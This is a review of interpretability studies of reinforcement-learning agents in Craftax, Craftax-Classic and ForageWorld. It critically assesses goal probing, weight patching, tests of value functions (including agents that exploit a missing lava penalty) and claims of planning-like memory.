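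If the agent keeps track of a current goal, a linear probe might find it in the activations. The researcher trained probes to predict four things:

- the next achievement for which the agent will earn reward
- the next type of item it will gather
- the next item it will craft
- the next square in view that it will interact with

All four describe the agent's future behaviour, like the labels that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban. The probes were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes trained on the raw observation. The researcher thinks this is because the player's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. For example, a player who has just made a first wooden pickaxe and is standing next to a rock will probably mine stone.

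The researcher also tried to steer the agent towards other goals by adding the probes' vectors to its activations. This did not work, though the write-up gives no figures.

*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent's activations contain no more information about these goals than the observation does, and that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The first conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. If the observation already predicts the next item almost perfectly, a probe on the activations can't do much better, even if the agent represents a goal. In Sokoban, the baseline probes were weak enough that a probe on the activations could do better.

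The baseline also had an advantage in size, with a separate weight for each of its 8,268 inputs for every possible answer. The activations in one layer must be far fewer, because a single weight matrix connecting 8,268 units to 8,268 others would have 68 million entries, far more than the whole network. With so many inputs, the baseline may pick up regularities that a smaller probe would find only if they were easy to read from the network's activations.

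Comparing only the final accuracy of probes can also hide differences in how easily they learn a concept. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) measured this as well as accuracy for transformer agents in XLand-MiniGrid, in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a probe on a small part of the data, tested it on the next part, added that part to the training data, and repeated this until the data ran out. If two probes reach the same final accuracy, the one that becomes accurate with far fewer examples gets a better score. In Craftax, this measure might have shown that a probe learns the agent's next task more easily from its activations than from the observation, even though the final accuracies were similar.

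A more direct test would use only moments when the observation does not determine the agent's next task, for example when coal and a cow are equally close and the agent needs both. If the activations predicted the agent's choice and the observation did not, the network would represent more than the scene. That extra information could still concern the next action rather than a goal, so the researcher would also have to change those activations and see whether the agent pursued the other task.

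The failed steering is better evidence against a simple goal representation, but it doesn't rule one out either. A probe for "next item: stone" may have learned to detect a wooden pickaxe in the inventory, because the two usually go together. Adding the probe's vector would then add the information that the agent has a pickaxe, rather than set stone as its goal. Some of the Sokoban probes likewise picked up signals that had no effect on the agent's moves.

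### Copying the most-changed weights

The second method searches for goals in the weights. Even if the activations don't explicitly represent a goal, some weights might determine how strongly the agent favors actions that serve a particular purpose, such as hunting cows. The idea came from research on language models, where copying a small share of the weights from a fine-tuned model into the original reproduces much of the effect of fine-tuning.

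The researcher first made a copy of the trained agent and trained it for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for example one that pays only for killing cows. This fine-tuning had a heavy penalty on the absolute change in each weight. If θ is a weight in the original agent and θ′ is the same weight after fine-tuning, such a penalty has the form

λ × Σ |θ′ − θ|

where the sum runs over all weights and λ sets how strict the penalty is. A penalty of this kind encourages training to leave most weights almost untouched and concentrate the changes in a few.

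The researcher then ranked the weights by how much they had changed, copied only the top k% into the original agent, and ran this patched agent for 1,000 episodes to measure how much it earned under the new reward. The results are scaled so that 0 is what the original agent earns under that reward.

The study used 12 new rewards:

| The new reward pays for | Versions | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
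| Killing a creature | Cows, snails, zombies, skeletons | Nothing, though weapons help |
| Crafting an item | Torches, arrows | Wood and either coal or stone, at a crafting table |
| Gathering a material | Wood, stone, coal, iron | A pickaxe, except for wood |
| Placing stone | On water, on lava | Stone, and a way to the water or lava |

Copying 500 to 50,000 of the fine-tuned agent's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent was enough to make it do as well under the new reward as the fully fine-tuned one. The write-up's example episodes show agents crafting torches, placing stone on water and killing cows after 1% of their weights were replaced.

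#### Overlap between goals

The researcher compared which weights had changed most for different rewards. The sets overlapped noticeably, especially for tasks that call for similar skills. For example, the sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons shared many weights.

Repeating the fine-tuning for the same reward with five different environment seeds also changed many of the same weights. This overlap could hardly happen by chance. If each run picked 25,000 of the 5 million weights at random, the expected number that all five picked would be 5,000,000 × 0.005⁵, or about 0.00002.

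The researcher takes this as evidence that at least some of these weights are specific to the task. But random selection is a weak baseline. All five runs started from the same trained agent, and some of its weights may change a lot under almost any new reward, perhaps because they directly affect the choice of action. That would explain part of the overlap between different rewards, though it wouldn't as easily explain why similar tasks overlap more. Fine-tuning the agent further on its original reward would show which weights change anyway, but the write-up doesn't include this comparison.

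#### Two goals at once

The researcher also copied the weights for two rewards into the same agent, averaging the two values of any weight that appeared in both sets. For most pairs, the agent then pursued both goals and kept much of the improvement that each set produced alone, so the researcher calls the sets modular.

This result is useful because one set of changes could easily have disrupted the other. It suggests that the agent has no single place where one goal has to displace another. If the weights had worked by writing "cow" or "torch" into a shared slot for the current goal, averaging and combining them would probably have produced more conflict. The agent could have separate tendencies to hunt and to craft, and the copied weights could strengthen both. The result would also fit a network that scores every available task and then pursues the best one.

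### Reflexes or goals that can be replaced?

*Searching for Goals* favours the view that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals rather than long-term reasoning that could be redirected to any goal. On this view, fine-tuning on coal strengthens habits such as walking towards visible coal. The researcher compares these habits to "shards", tendencies that become active in certain situations, and calls the evidence on whether the weights evaluate goals inconclusive.

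The weight experiment fits this reading but tests it only weakly. Fine-tuning ran for 50 million steps, 5% of the agent's original training, which may be enough to build new habits as well as adjust old ones. The number of changed weights is also small partly because the penalty favours small, concentrated changes. A few hundred weights can have a large effect if they are close to the output. For example, making the agent more likely to place stone whenever the player faces water could earn a lot under the water reward without changing the agent's long-term goals.

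All 12 tasks were also useful to the agent during training. Ten earned reward, at least the first time the agent completed them, and the other two, placing stone on water and on lava, help it get around. The experiment therefore could not show whether the agent would pursue a goal that had been no use to it in training. That is the crucial test for retargeting, because a general procedure for reaching goals should also work for new ones.

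Torches are the most interesting case because they require several steps. But the original agent already gathers wood and coal and builds crafting tables, since these earn reward, so the copied weights may only have to make it craft torches more often once it has the materials. Researchers could test this by starting the patched agent with plenty of wood but no coal. An agent that works backward from the torch should look for coal right away, while one with stronger habits might keep chopping trees.

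A test of a simpler agent gives the reflex view some support. In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the crafting recipes in Craftax-Classic. An ordinary PPO agent collected a diamond in 34.8% of episodes under the normal rules, but in only 5.1% when an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one. Its success also fell to 3.1% when an iron sword required three pieces of iron, although a sword isn't needed to mine a diamond. The agent seems to have followed a routine that included the sword rather than working backwards from the diamond, though this may be partly because swords also earn reward.

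#### Too little skill

Long-term reasoning might also appear only in better players. In *SCALAR*, a PPO agent with a similar transformer memory and the same billion steps of training entered the first dungeon in 96.5% of episodes but never reached the next floor, the Gnomish Mines, which requires killing eight orcs. If the agent in *Searching for Goals* played about as well, it hardly ever saw the parts of Craftax where preparation matters most, such as the lower floors that are deadly without armour.

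The way PPO handles rare actions may keep agents at this level for a long time. The action for going down a ladder is useless almost everywhere, so training makes it less likely. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues found that it also becomes less likely on the few squares where it would work. In their agent, the probability of descending while standing on a ladder fell from about 2.3% to less than 0.01% within 50 million steps, and took over 100 million steps to rise back above 1%. So an agent may avoid the lower floors because of a side effect of training, even if its network could represent reaching them as a goal.

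However, skill alone doesn't fully explain the result. The Sokoban agents showed signs of planning within their first 70 million training steps. Craftax is a harder game, but a billion steps would have been plenty of time for plans to appear if the early game had rewarded them.

#### A game that rewards reacting to what is visible

Craftax probably didn't reward the agent much for planning far ahead. Each step from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe earns its own reward, so the agent can learn the steps one at a time, without having to gather wood for the sake of a pickaxe it will make much later. Matthews and colleagues suspect that rewards in Craftax come often enough for ordinary reinforcement learning, which would explain why adding exploration bonuses did not help their agents.

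The main exception in Craftax-Classic is eating a plant, because a sapling takes about 600 steps to ripen and the agent has to stay alive in the meantime. In *SCALAR*, the two PPO agents with memory never ate one after a billion training steps, whereas a feedforward PPO agent did in 23.9% of episodes, so having a memory evidently does not make an agent use it for long-term tasks.

The high scores of the baseline probes also fit this explanation. The agent's next task was usually predictable from what it could see and what it was carrying, so a policy that reacts only to the current observation could do most of what this agent did. Researchers who want an agent to rely on something it cannot see need a different task, and ForageWorld, a foraging environment, is one attempt at this. In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, but the right push often depends on consequences many moves later.

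This seems to me

 the most likely explanation for the probing results,

 and it is compatible with the view that the agent runs on reflexes. It also limits that view to this agent in the part of the game it had mastered, and says little about what a transformer could learn in a game that punished short-sighted play.

#### Goals in a form the probes could not find

The network's design may also have affected what the probes could find. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues could use the DRC's grid-shaped memory as a guide to where a plan might be. A transformer that receives the scene as one long list has no such natural place for a map of future moves. The four concepts in *Searching for Goals* also cover only the agent's next task, so the probes could have missed a plan spanning several tasks or a score for each possible task.

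The agents with 512 goals show that an agent can pursue a goal without its network representing that goal as the current one. One of the networks that Matthews, Jackson and colleagues trained never receives the goal as an input. It estimates the value of every action for all 512 goals at once, and the chosen goal only determines which estimates the agent uses. A probe could find the current goal in this network only through traces that the agent's earlier behaviour leaves in its observations.

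Their other networks receive the goal together with the observation, so they would be a good test of the probing method. Researchers could give such an agent different goals in the same scene, making it impossible to infer the goal from the scene alone, and then try to read and replace the goal in the later layers. If that worked, the method's failure on an agent without assigned goals would be much stronger evidence that the agent has no goal to replace.

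## Craftax-Classic: what a value function knows about its world

In Craftax, probes for the agent's next task did no better than probes on the raw observation. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen instead studied an agent's critic, in the simpler game Craftax-Classic. They changed details of the game, such as whether the player carries a pickaxe, and recorded the critic's new estimate of future reward. Their evidence supports only the claim that these estimates respond sensibly to many of the game's rules, which is weaker than their conclusion that the critic contains a model of its world. They also found that the agent usually ended its episodes by walking into lava.

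### One change at a time

The agent trained with PPO for 100 billion steps. Naderi and colleagues studied the copy saved after 10 billion, when the gains from further training had begun to shrink. The agent has no memory, and its observation is a list of 1,345 numbers describing the player's condition, inventory and surroundings (a window of 7 by 9 squares). This copy completed 20 of the game's 22 achievements in more than 90% of episodes, the exceptions being collecting a diamond and eating a plant.

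The critic estimates the discounted sum of future rewards,

V = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

averaged over the ways the game might continue. Here r₁ is the reward for the next step and γ is 0.99. An achievement worth 1 therefore counts for about 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and 0.05 if it is 300 steps away.

The researchers took states from 10,000 recorded episodes, made copies that differed in one or two features, and had the critic value each copy. The rules of the game determine which copy should have the highest value. The success rate is the share of states in which the critic's values followed the expected order.

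This is a causal intervention on the observation, whereas the Sokoban studies changed the network's activations. The intervention shows which features affect the critic's estimate, but not how the network computes it.

### The diamond test

If the critic had learned only to associate diamonds with reward, a visible diamond would raise its value estimate whether or not the player had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it.

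To test this, the researchers took the state just before the first diamond was mined in each of 3,504 episodes. They dropped 21 states in which the player had the materials to make another pickaxe. They made four versions of each remaining state, with the pickaxe kept or removed and the diamond kept or replaced by stone. The version with both the pickaxe and the diamond should have the highest value, and it did in 3,330 of 3,483 states (95.61%). If the four values were ordered at random, that version would rank highest 25% of the time.

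However, a critic could pass without knowing that the diamond requires the pickaxe. These invented values show how:

| Version | Critic that adds two bonuses | Critic that knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and pickaxe | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Diamond only | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pickaxe only | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both critics give the first version the highest value, but the pickaxe adds 0.2 for the first critic whether or not there is a diamond, while for the second it adds 0.8 with a diamond and nothing without one. Comparing the pickaxe's effect with and without a diamond would therefore be a better test than the order alone. The real critic probably combines the two features to some extent, because in other tests extra tools tended to lower its estimate.

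The test also covers only diamonds that the player is about to mine. As Naderi and colleagues note, it does not show whether the critic can detect that a distant diamond is reachable.

### Progress, plants and thirst

The researchers ran similar tests for other parts of the game:

| Test | Expected order | States or pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | Highest value with both iron and a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% |
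| Plant | Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Inventory | Late inventory lowers the value of both early and late scenes | 10,000 | 89.1% |
| Water | Visible water adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| Food | Visible cows add most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

The plant test has the highest success rate but is also the easiest. It compares only two versions, so a random guess would pass half the time. The player is also already facing the plant and about to eat it, so a critic could pass by associating the sight of a ripe plant with an immediate reward.

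An agent that has already completed many achievements has less reward left to earn. It cannot remember what it has done, but its tools and materials are a partial record. For each episode, the researchers took one observation a fifth of the way through and another at four fifths, then swapped their inventories. The late inventory usually lowered the critic's value estimate, even when the surroundings came from early in the episode. The critic evidently uses the inventory as a sign of progress.

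For water and food, the researchers measured how much a visible resource raised the value estimate at different levels of health and need. When health was low, visible water raised the estimate more for a thirsty player than for one with plenty of water in 98.47% of states. When the player was thirsty, it raised the estimate more at low health than at full health in only 85.63% of states, so most of the failures concern health.

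### The orderings improve as the agent does

Naderi and colleagues also ran the iron, diamond and plant tests on copies saved throughout training. The results were noisy at first, but the success rates rose once the agent had begun to complete the achievement in question. The share of episodes in which it did so grew at very different speeds:

| Training steps | Collect iron | Collect diamond | Eat plant |
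|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 million | 76.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 billion | 93.4% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 billion | 98.3% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 41.7% | 52.8% |

This pattern follows from what a critic learns to predict. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives the usual objective, which is to minimise the average of (V − G)², where V is the critic's estimate and G is the return the agent received. The best estimate for a state is therefore the current policy's average return from that state. If the policy never mines diamonds, an accurate critic should give no extra value to a diamond and a pickaxe, even if it contained the rule. The tests therefore measure what the critic has learned about this policy as well as about the game.

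### Why most episodes ended in lava

Lava ended 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes. The share was 78.0% among episodes in which the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% among the others. In Craftax-Classic, walking into lava ends the episode without a negative reward, whereas an agent that dies of hunger, thirst or combat receives a reward of −0.1 for each health point it loses before dying.

Suppose the player has full health and has completed every achievement. The only way to earn more reward is to lose health and then regain it. Naderi and colleagues point out that this can never pay, because the loss comes first and the gain is discounted more. If the player loses a point at step D and regains it at step U, the two rewards add up to

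−0.1 × γ^(D−1) + 0.1 × γ^(U−1)

which is negative whenever U is later than D. With a loss at step 1 and a recovery 26 steps later, the total is −0.1 + 0.077, or −0.023.

Dying slowly reduces a player's total reward much more than dying in lava, which carries no penalty. In Hafner's (2021) code for the original Crafter, a player who has run out of food, water or energy loses one health point every 16 steps. Assuming Craftax-Classic uses the same timing, a player who starts at full health and never recovers loses 0.9 reward in total, or about 0.44 after discounting.

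The behaviour seems to depend on a small difference between Crafter and Craftax-Classic. In Hafner's code for Crafter, lava sets the player's health to zero, so walking into it at full health immediately reduces the reward by 0.9, which is worse than slowly starving. This fits the explanation in Hafner (2021), *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, that dying needs no separate penalty because the reward already penalises lost health. In Craftax-Classic, lava apparently ends the episode without this loss of health. Matthews and colleagues tried to copy Crafter's rules closely, and their list of differences does not mention lava, but the documentation of EnvPool, which includes a C++ version of the game, lists lava and death as separate ways for an episode to end.

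Most episodes without a diamond also ended in lava, even though those players could still have earned a point, so having nothing left to gain can't be the whole explanation. The discount factor probably explains part of this, since it reduces the value of a diamond 300 steps away to 0.05, half the penalty for losing one health point now. An agent without memory also can't deliberately return to a place it has seen.

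Some of these deaths could also be accidents, since an agent has little reason to learn to avoid lava if falling in carries no penalty. But the player's condition suggests that many were not. Just before entering lava, the player had food, water or energy at two or below in 99.2% of cases, yet had full health in 57.2%. Dying early avoids the most lost reward when supplies are low but health is still full. The critic's estimate was also negative in 71.84% of these states. This is weaker evidence, because the estimates are close to zero for most of an episode, and many ordinary late states may also have slightly negative estimates.

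The rewards are enough to explain the agent's behaviour, which Naderi and colleagues compare to that of a depressed person who sees nothing left to live for. The behaviour comes from a fault in the reward rather than from goal misgeneralization, since the agent acts this way in the game it trained on and avoids real penalties by doing so.

#### A penalty for dying

A second agent was trained with a 2-point penalty for any death, including in lava. A player who dies in lava now loses 2 points immediately, while one who starves slowly loses about 0.92 after discounting (0.44 for lost health and 0.48 for the delayed penalty), so even a player who can't find water does better by staying alive as long as possible. The second agent stopped ending its episodes in lava and did considerably better at collecting diamonds and eating plants, the two achievements that most depend on surviving for a long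 time.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two agents' learning rates, which set how large each update is, fell on different schedules. After 10 billion steps, the second agent's learning rate had reached zero, but the first agent was only a tenth of the way through its schedule. A lower learning rate often improves performance by itself. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for Crafter, reports that a death penalty had a similar effect on another agent, which had been ending episodes early when it had no achievements left to complete. With the penalty, it survived longer and scored higher.

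### When the expected order is wrong

The success rates assume that the researchers chose the right order, which isn't always clear. Naderi and colleagues report that the critic usually gives a player next to stone a lower value with a wooden pickaxe than without one. They attribute this to the critic relying heavily on the inventory. But the lower value may be correct, because a player without the pickaxe can still earn one point for making it and another for mining the stone. A critic that had learned the rule for stone perfectly could therefore fail a test like the one for diamonds.

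The expected order for water has a similar problem. With the timings from Hafner's code, and counting only the rewards for health, access to water is worth about 0.44 to a thirsty player with full health, because it prevents a slow death. It is worth the same to a thirsty player with two health points: 0.16 for preventing death and 0.28 for the seven points the player can then regain. Low health makes water more valuable mainly when death would keep the player from unlocking more achievements. The critic may therefore have been right in some of the 18% of states that failed the test.

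Some edited states may also never occur in play. Replacing a late scene's inventory with an early one can put a player with no pickaxe in a tunnel that only a pickaxe could have dug. The critic was never trained on returns from such states, so its estimates there may be arbitrary. Other edits change what the observation implies about the past. Removing an iron pickaxe makes it look as if the player has not yet made one and could still earn the reward for doing so.

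Researchers could use the simulator to test the critic without relying on hand-chosen orderings. They could load an edited state, run the policy from it many times, and compare the average return with the critic's estimate. This would also measure the size of the critic's error. The diamond test counts any difference in value, however small. Repeating it with a minimum difference of 0.00001 did not change the result, but that threshold is tiny compared with the achievement's value of 1.

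All the success rates come from one training run, and the agent with the death penalty used the same random seed. The confidence interval for the diamond test, 94.92% to 96.27%, describes how precisely the researchers measured this one critic. A critic from another run might rely less on the inventory or learn the rules in a different order.

### Is it a world model?

Naderi and colleagues describe a world model as something that lets an agent predict the future from past inputs, and argue that a critic needs an implicit one to be effective. A critic predicts how much reward the agent will earn. Accurate predictions have to depend on the game's rules, since a diamond is worth more to a player who can mine it.

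But a value function can be accurate without predicting what happens next. A table could list every possible observation with the average return that followed it. This table would pass every test in which the expected order is correct, yet it would contain no information about which state follows which action.

The real critic can't be such a table, because there are too many possible observations to store. It must have learned regularities that apply to new maps, and some of them, such as the link between tools and materials, reflect the game's rules. "Implicit world model" is a fair description if it means only this. The Sokoban agent provides evidence of a stronger kind of world model, since its weights encode where a box ends up after a push. Naderi and colleagues examined only the critic's final output, so their method could not have found such a mechanism.

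The results provide even less evidence about planning. PPO uses the critic only during training, so deleting it afterwards would not change how the agent plays. In Matthews and colleagues' standard PPO agent for Craftax, the critic and the policy are separate networks, so the policy has no access to what the critic has computed.

A critic may also contain information that the policy does not use. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested this with a different agent by sampling four actions from the policy at each step, trying each in a copy of the environment, and choosing the one whose resulting state the critic valued most. This raised the success rate to 70.4%, from 56.9% with a majority vote among the four actions. The combined system looks one step ahead, but the environment supplies the next states and the critic only values them.

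The same experiment would be easy to run in Craftax-Classic, and would show whether the critic's estimates are good enough to improve the agent's choices. To test for a world model, researchers would have to examine the critic's activations. They could train probes on them to predict the next observation after a given action, and compare these with baseline probes given the same action. If the critic's probes predicted no better than the baselines, its sensitivity to the rules would probably come from learned associations between situations and returns.

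## ForageWorld: memory and planning-like behaviour in a foraging agent

The Craftax-Classic agent could not deliberately return to a lake it had walked away from, because it had no memory. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) turned Craftax into ForageWorld, a foraging game in which agents without memory do badly. They studied its agents much as biologists study foraging animals. There is good evidence that the agents use memory, but the evidence that they plan is much weaker, because a network that only tracks the agent's position could produce most of it.

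### A large world seen through a small window

ForageWorld is a grid of 96 by 96 squares. The agent starts in the middle and sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the arena. It has to eat, drink and sleep while avoiding predators, which chase it when they have a clear line of sight. Lakes never run dry, but food runs out. Cows appear in certain patches and wander from there, and once the agent has eaten them, new ones take a while to appear, so the agent has to leave a patch and come back later. Every episode takes place in a new arena, so the agent cannot learn in training where the food is.

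Craftax pays for achievements, whereas ForageWorld pays the agent for staying in good condition. At each step, the reward is

0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where "sign" is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An agent with all four values above 5 earns 0.5 per step, and each value that falls below 5 costs it 0.2. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only when all four are above the threshold, but by their formula an agent with two values below 5 still earns 0.1. An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 100,000 steps, a limit that even good agents rarely reach.

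Suppose the agent has emptied a patch, walked 40 squares away and become hungry again. It now sees only grass, and would see the same grass whether the patch lay to the north or south. To go back on purpose, it needs some memory of where the patch is.

### What the agents need

The standard agent has a 512-unit GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler alternative to the LSTM, and about 6.5 million weights in total. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained it with PPO for 3 billion steps, which took one to two days on a single GPU.

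The researchers also trained most agents to predict their position relative to their starting point, using a separate output and penalising the squared error. The agent never receives its position as an input, so it has to infer it from its movements and what it sees. Biologists call this path integration, and ants and bees do something similar. In some agents, the researchers also removed 90% of the weights partway through training to imitate the sparse wiring of brains.

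Comparing variants of the agent shows which features matter:

| Change to the agent | Effect |
|---|---|
| No recurrence | Much worse; the agent gets trapped in small loops and dies earlier |
| 64 recurrent units instead of 512 | Much worse |
| No position training | Worse in large arenas but not in small ones |
| 90% of weights removed | About as good, and its position is easier to decode |
| View limited to the squares ahead | Learns faster at first and explores farther early in training |
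| Unable to hurt predators | Survives about as long |

The last row suggests the agents mainly avoid predators rather than fight them. The first row shows that memory helps, but it doesn't show what the agent remembers, since an agent that remembered only which way it had been heading could also escape small loops.

*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in a simpler grid world where agents gather mushrooms. Recurrent agents coped better with the limited view than feedforward ones, as did agents with simple traces of past observations, so memory can help with foraging even when the task doesn't require a map. Tang and colleagues also object that the ForageWorld agent required privileged information, since its position served as a training target. Agents without this target did just as well in small arenas, so "required" is too strong, but the target matters a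 great deal for what researchers later found in the network.

### Why study behaviour first

In ForageWorld, very different strategies can earn similar rewards, so a reward curve doesn't reveal which one an agent has learned. For example, the agents with a limited view searched differently from the others, but this difference was barely visible in their final reward. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should describe behaviour in detail and analyse it together with the network's activations. They point out that neuroscientists have often failed to explain a computation from neural activity alone, and that common measures of similarity between networks can lead to contradictory conclusions.

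The researchers' own path analysis supports this case. At the start of an episode, the agent loops out from its starting point and back, each time in a new direction and in a wider loop. After covering much of the arena, it begins to travel directly between patches it has already found, though it still explores a little. The agent gets no direct reward for exploring, and the researchers had not expected such an orderly search.

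In *ForageWorld*, Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) compare the agents' loops to those of ants and bees, and their change from exploring to revisiting to that of mice in a maze. The insect comparison is based only on how a few drawn paths look. The paper also reports that agents travel directly to patches they have not seen for hundreds of steps, which is more important for the question of memory.

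Simmons-Edler and colleagues applied a clustering method from animal ecology to describe movement more objectively. It sorts movement by step length and sharpness of turns, measured over seven time steps. The method identified short-, medium- and long-range movement. Short-range movement was common near food, and medium-range movement often coincided with predators. The agent's food level, nearby cows and its error in predicting its own position also helped predict which type of movement it would use.

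The same kind of analysis showed that the agents' behaviour changed abruptly during training. For about 20,000 updates, or 1.3 billion steps, agents stayed near the starting point and waited, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". They then began to travel much farther and make more tools. The researchers also removed weights from the sparsely wired agents at 20,000 updates, so it would be worth checking whether the change happens at the same point in agents that keep all their weights.

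### How the agent chooses a patch

Once an agent knows several patches, what makes it return to one rather than another? The researchers used a generalized linear model, a standard tool for studying animals' decisions. For a yes-or-no choice, this is the logistic regression that also predicted the maze mouse's choices:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that the agent chooses a patch, each x is a fact about the patch's history, and each b is a fitted coefficient. They looked at the situation 50 steps before each time the agent ate at a patch, and fitted one model to 7,978 cases from five agents. The last column below is e^b, the factor by which the odds of choosing a patch change when x rises by one unit (apparently one standard deviation).

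| Fact about the patch | Coefficient | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | × 0.55 |
| Cows seen there | +0.531 | × 1.70 |
| Error in the agent's predicted position there | +0.095 | × 1.10 |
| Predators met there | −0.093 | × 0.91 |
| Rate of eating there | −0.080 | × 0.92 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | × 0.94 |
| Rate of drinking there | +0.007 | × 1.01 (not significant) |

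All of these make sense for a forager with a good memory, except perhaps the attraction to places where the agent misjudges its position. The researchers suggest the agent may go there to reduce its uncertainty. They also describe a mild preference for patches where it had spent more time, but its coefficient is negative.

The model predicts the choices only slightly better than chance. Its log-likelihood of −5,019.4 implies that it assigned the actual outcome an average probability (geometric mean) of about 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

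The two large effects could also arise with little memory. The model doesn't include distance, and a patch the agent left recently is usually close by, so an agent that wandered would return to recent patches more often than to old ones. It would also seem to prefer patches with many cows, because the analysis counts a choice only when the agent ends up eating. Fitting the same model to the researchers' existing agents without recurrence would show how much of the pattern appears without memory.

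Berg (2025) did include distance when analysing an LSTM version of the agent in *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*. This agent preferred patches that were close and patches it had visited recently, so distance may not explain the whole effect of recency. It also avoided patches where it had eaten a lot. Unlike the other agents, it showed no significant response to predators and was more likely to return to places where it had drunk. The smaller effects therefore seem to depend on the agent or the details of the analysis.

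### Decoding the past and the future

To see what the network remembers, Simmons-Edler and colleagues tried to read the agent's position from its hidden state h. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

(x, y) = A × h + b

Here x and y are the agent's coordinates relative to its starting point, A is a 2 by 512 table of weights, and b is a constant. Each time offset has its own decoder, so one predicts where the agent will be in 50 steps and another estimates where it was 50 steps ago. The decoders did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. They also worked across many arenas, so they did not depend on any one arena's layout.

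Berg's thesis shows how the choice of training and test data can inflate such a result. He trained a decoder on a random 75% of one episode's time steps and tested it on the rest, and it appeared to predict the agent's position 1,000 steps ahead. Because the hidden state changes gradually, almost every test step had close neighbours in the training data, so the decoder could in effect work out the time step and fill in the position from those neighbours. Berg then used many episodes, training on the first 75% of each and testing on the last 25%. With this split, the decoder could recover positions only about 100 steps into the past or future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues split their data the same way.

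A more serious problem is that an agent moves at most one square per step, so its current position is already a good guide to where it will be soon. If an agent is 30 squares from its starting point and wanders at random, after 100 steps it will typically be about 10 squares (the square root of 100) from where it is now. A decoder that uses the current position and predicts no movement will be wrong by about 10 squares, while one that always guesses the starting point will be wrong by about 32. The first decoder would appear to predict the agent's position 100 steps ahead, and to recover its position 100 steps earlier, although the agent had no plan.

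The study uses the agent's average displacement as its chance level, which does not rule this out. A stricter baseline would predict the agent's future position from its current one, much as Bush and colleagues' baseline probes in Sokoban used the raw observation.

Berg came close to this comparison by decoding the agent's movement relative to its current position instead of its position in the arena. The decoder did no better than the baseline for future movement, and only slightly better for the past 20 steps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise found that positions relative to the agent could be decoded only at chance level. They conclude that the network uses a map anchored to the starting point, but a network with no plan would give the same result.

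The network may still hold some information about where the agent is heading. The units that best predicted past and future positions overlapped less at longer offsets, especially in the sparse networks, whereas decoders that relied only on the current position should all use much the same units. But the lower overlap could instead arise because a decoder's weights become less reliable when there is less to decode. A linear decoder could also miss a plan stored in another form, such as the identity of the next patch.

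Foraging alone did not produce the decodable map either, since decoding fell to chance in agents without position training. Those agents still foraged, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that they moved in much the same way as agents with the training. Badman and colleagues, however, report that agents with position training explored more of the arena. The map seems to help in large arenas, but agents can evidently explore and revisit patches without a map that a linear decoder can read.

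### How much planning is in "planning-like"?

Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning are that an agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. ForageWorld provides at most correlational evidence that its agent forms plans, and that evidence is weak because the agent's current position could explain most of it.

The evidence for evaluation is all behavioural. The agent returns more often to patches where it has seen cows and less often to those where it has met predators. It might predict what will happen at each patch and compare the results, or it might simply have learned to move towards remembered cows and away from remembered danger. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge in a later article with the same title as the paper, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from a simple heuristic.

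Nobody has edited the hidden state of a ForageWorld agent to test whether plans affect its actions. Berg found that a decoder using only the 50 most informative units did nearly as well as decoders using all 512. He calls this a lesion analysis, but it removes units only from the decoder, not the agent. Training without the position target does change the agent, but it removes the agent's sense of its position rather than a plan.

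Editing a plan, as researchers did in Sokoban, would be harder here. Changing the position stored in the network might redirect the agent only by making it misjudge where it is. Researchers would first have to find a signal in the network that predicts the next patch better than the agent's position and recent movement do, then change that signal without altering the agent's estimate of its own position. The behavioural analysis suggests the next patch as a decoding target, since the agent appears to choose among patches, but the decoders predicted only positions at fixed times.

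A simpler test of memory would be to move a patch while the agent can't see it. An agent that remembers where the patch was should still walk there.

"Planning-like" reasonably describes an agent that travels directly to food it cannot see, as long as the term refers only to behaviour. But the 2026 article calls the decoding results a "strong indicator of planning" and describes the agent as planning its visits "up to hundreds of timesteps ahead". The decoding extended only 50 to 100 steps ahead, and "hundreds" describes the agent's memory of patches better than any planning. Training also gives little incentive to plan that far ahead, because the discount factor is 0.99, as in Craftax-Classic, and the agent eats about once every 95 steps.
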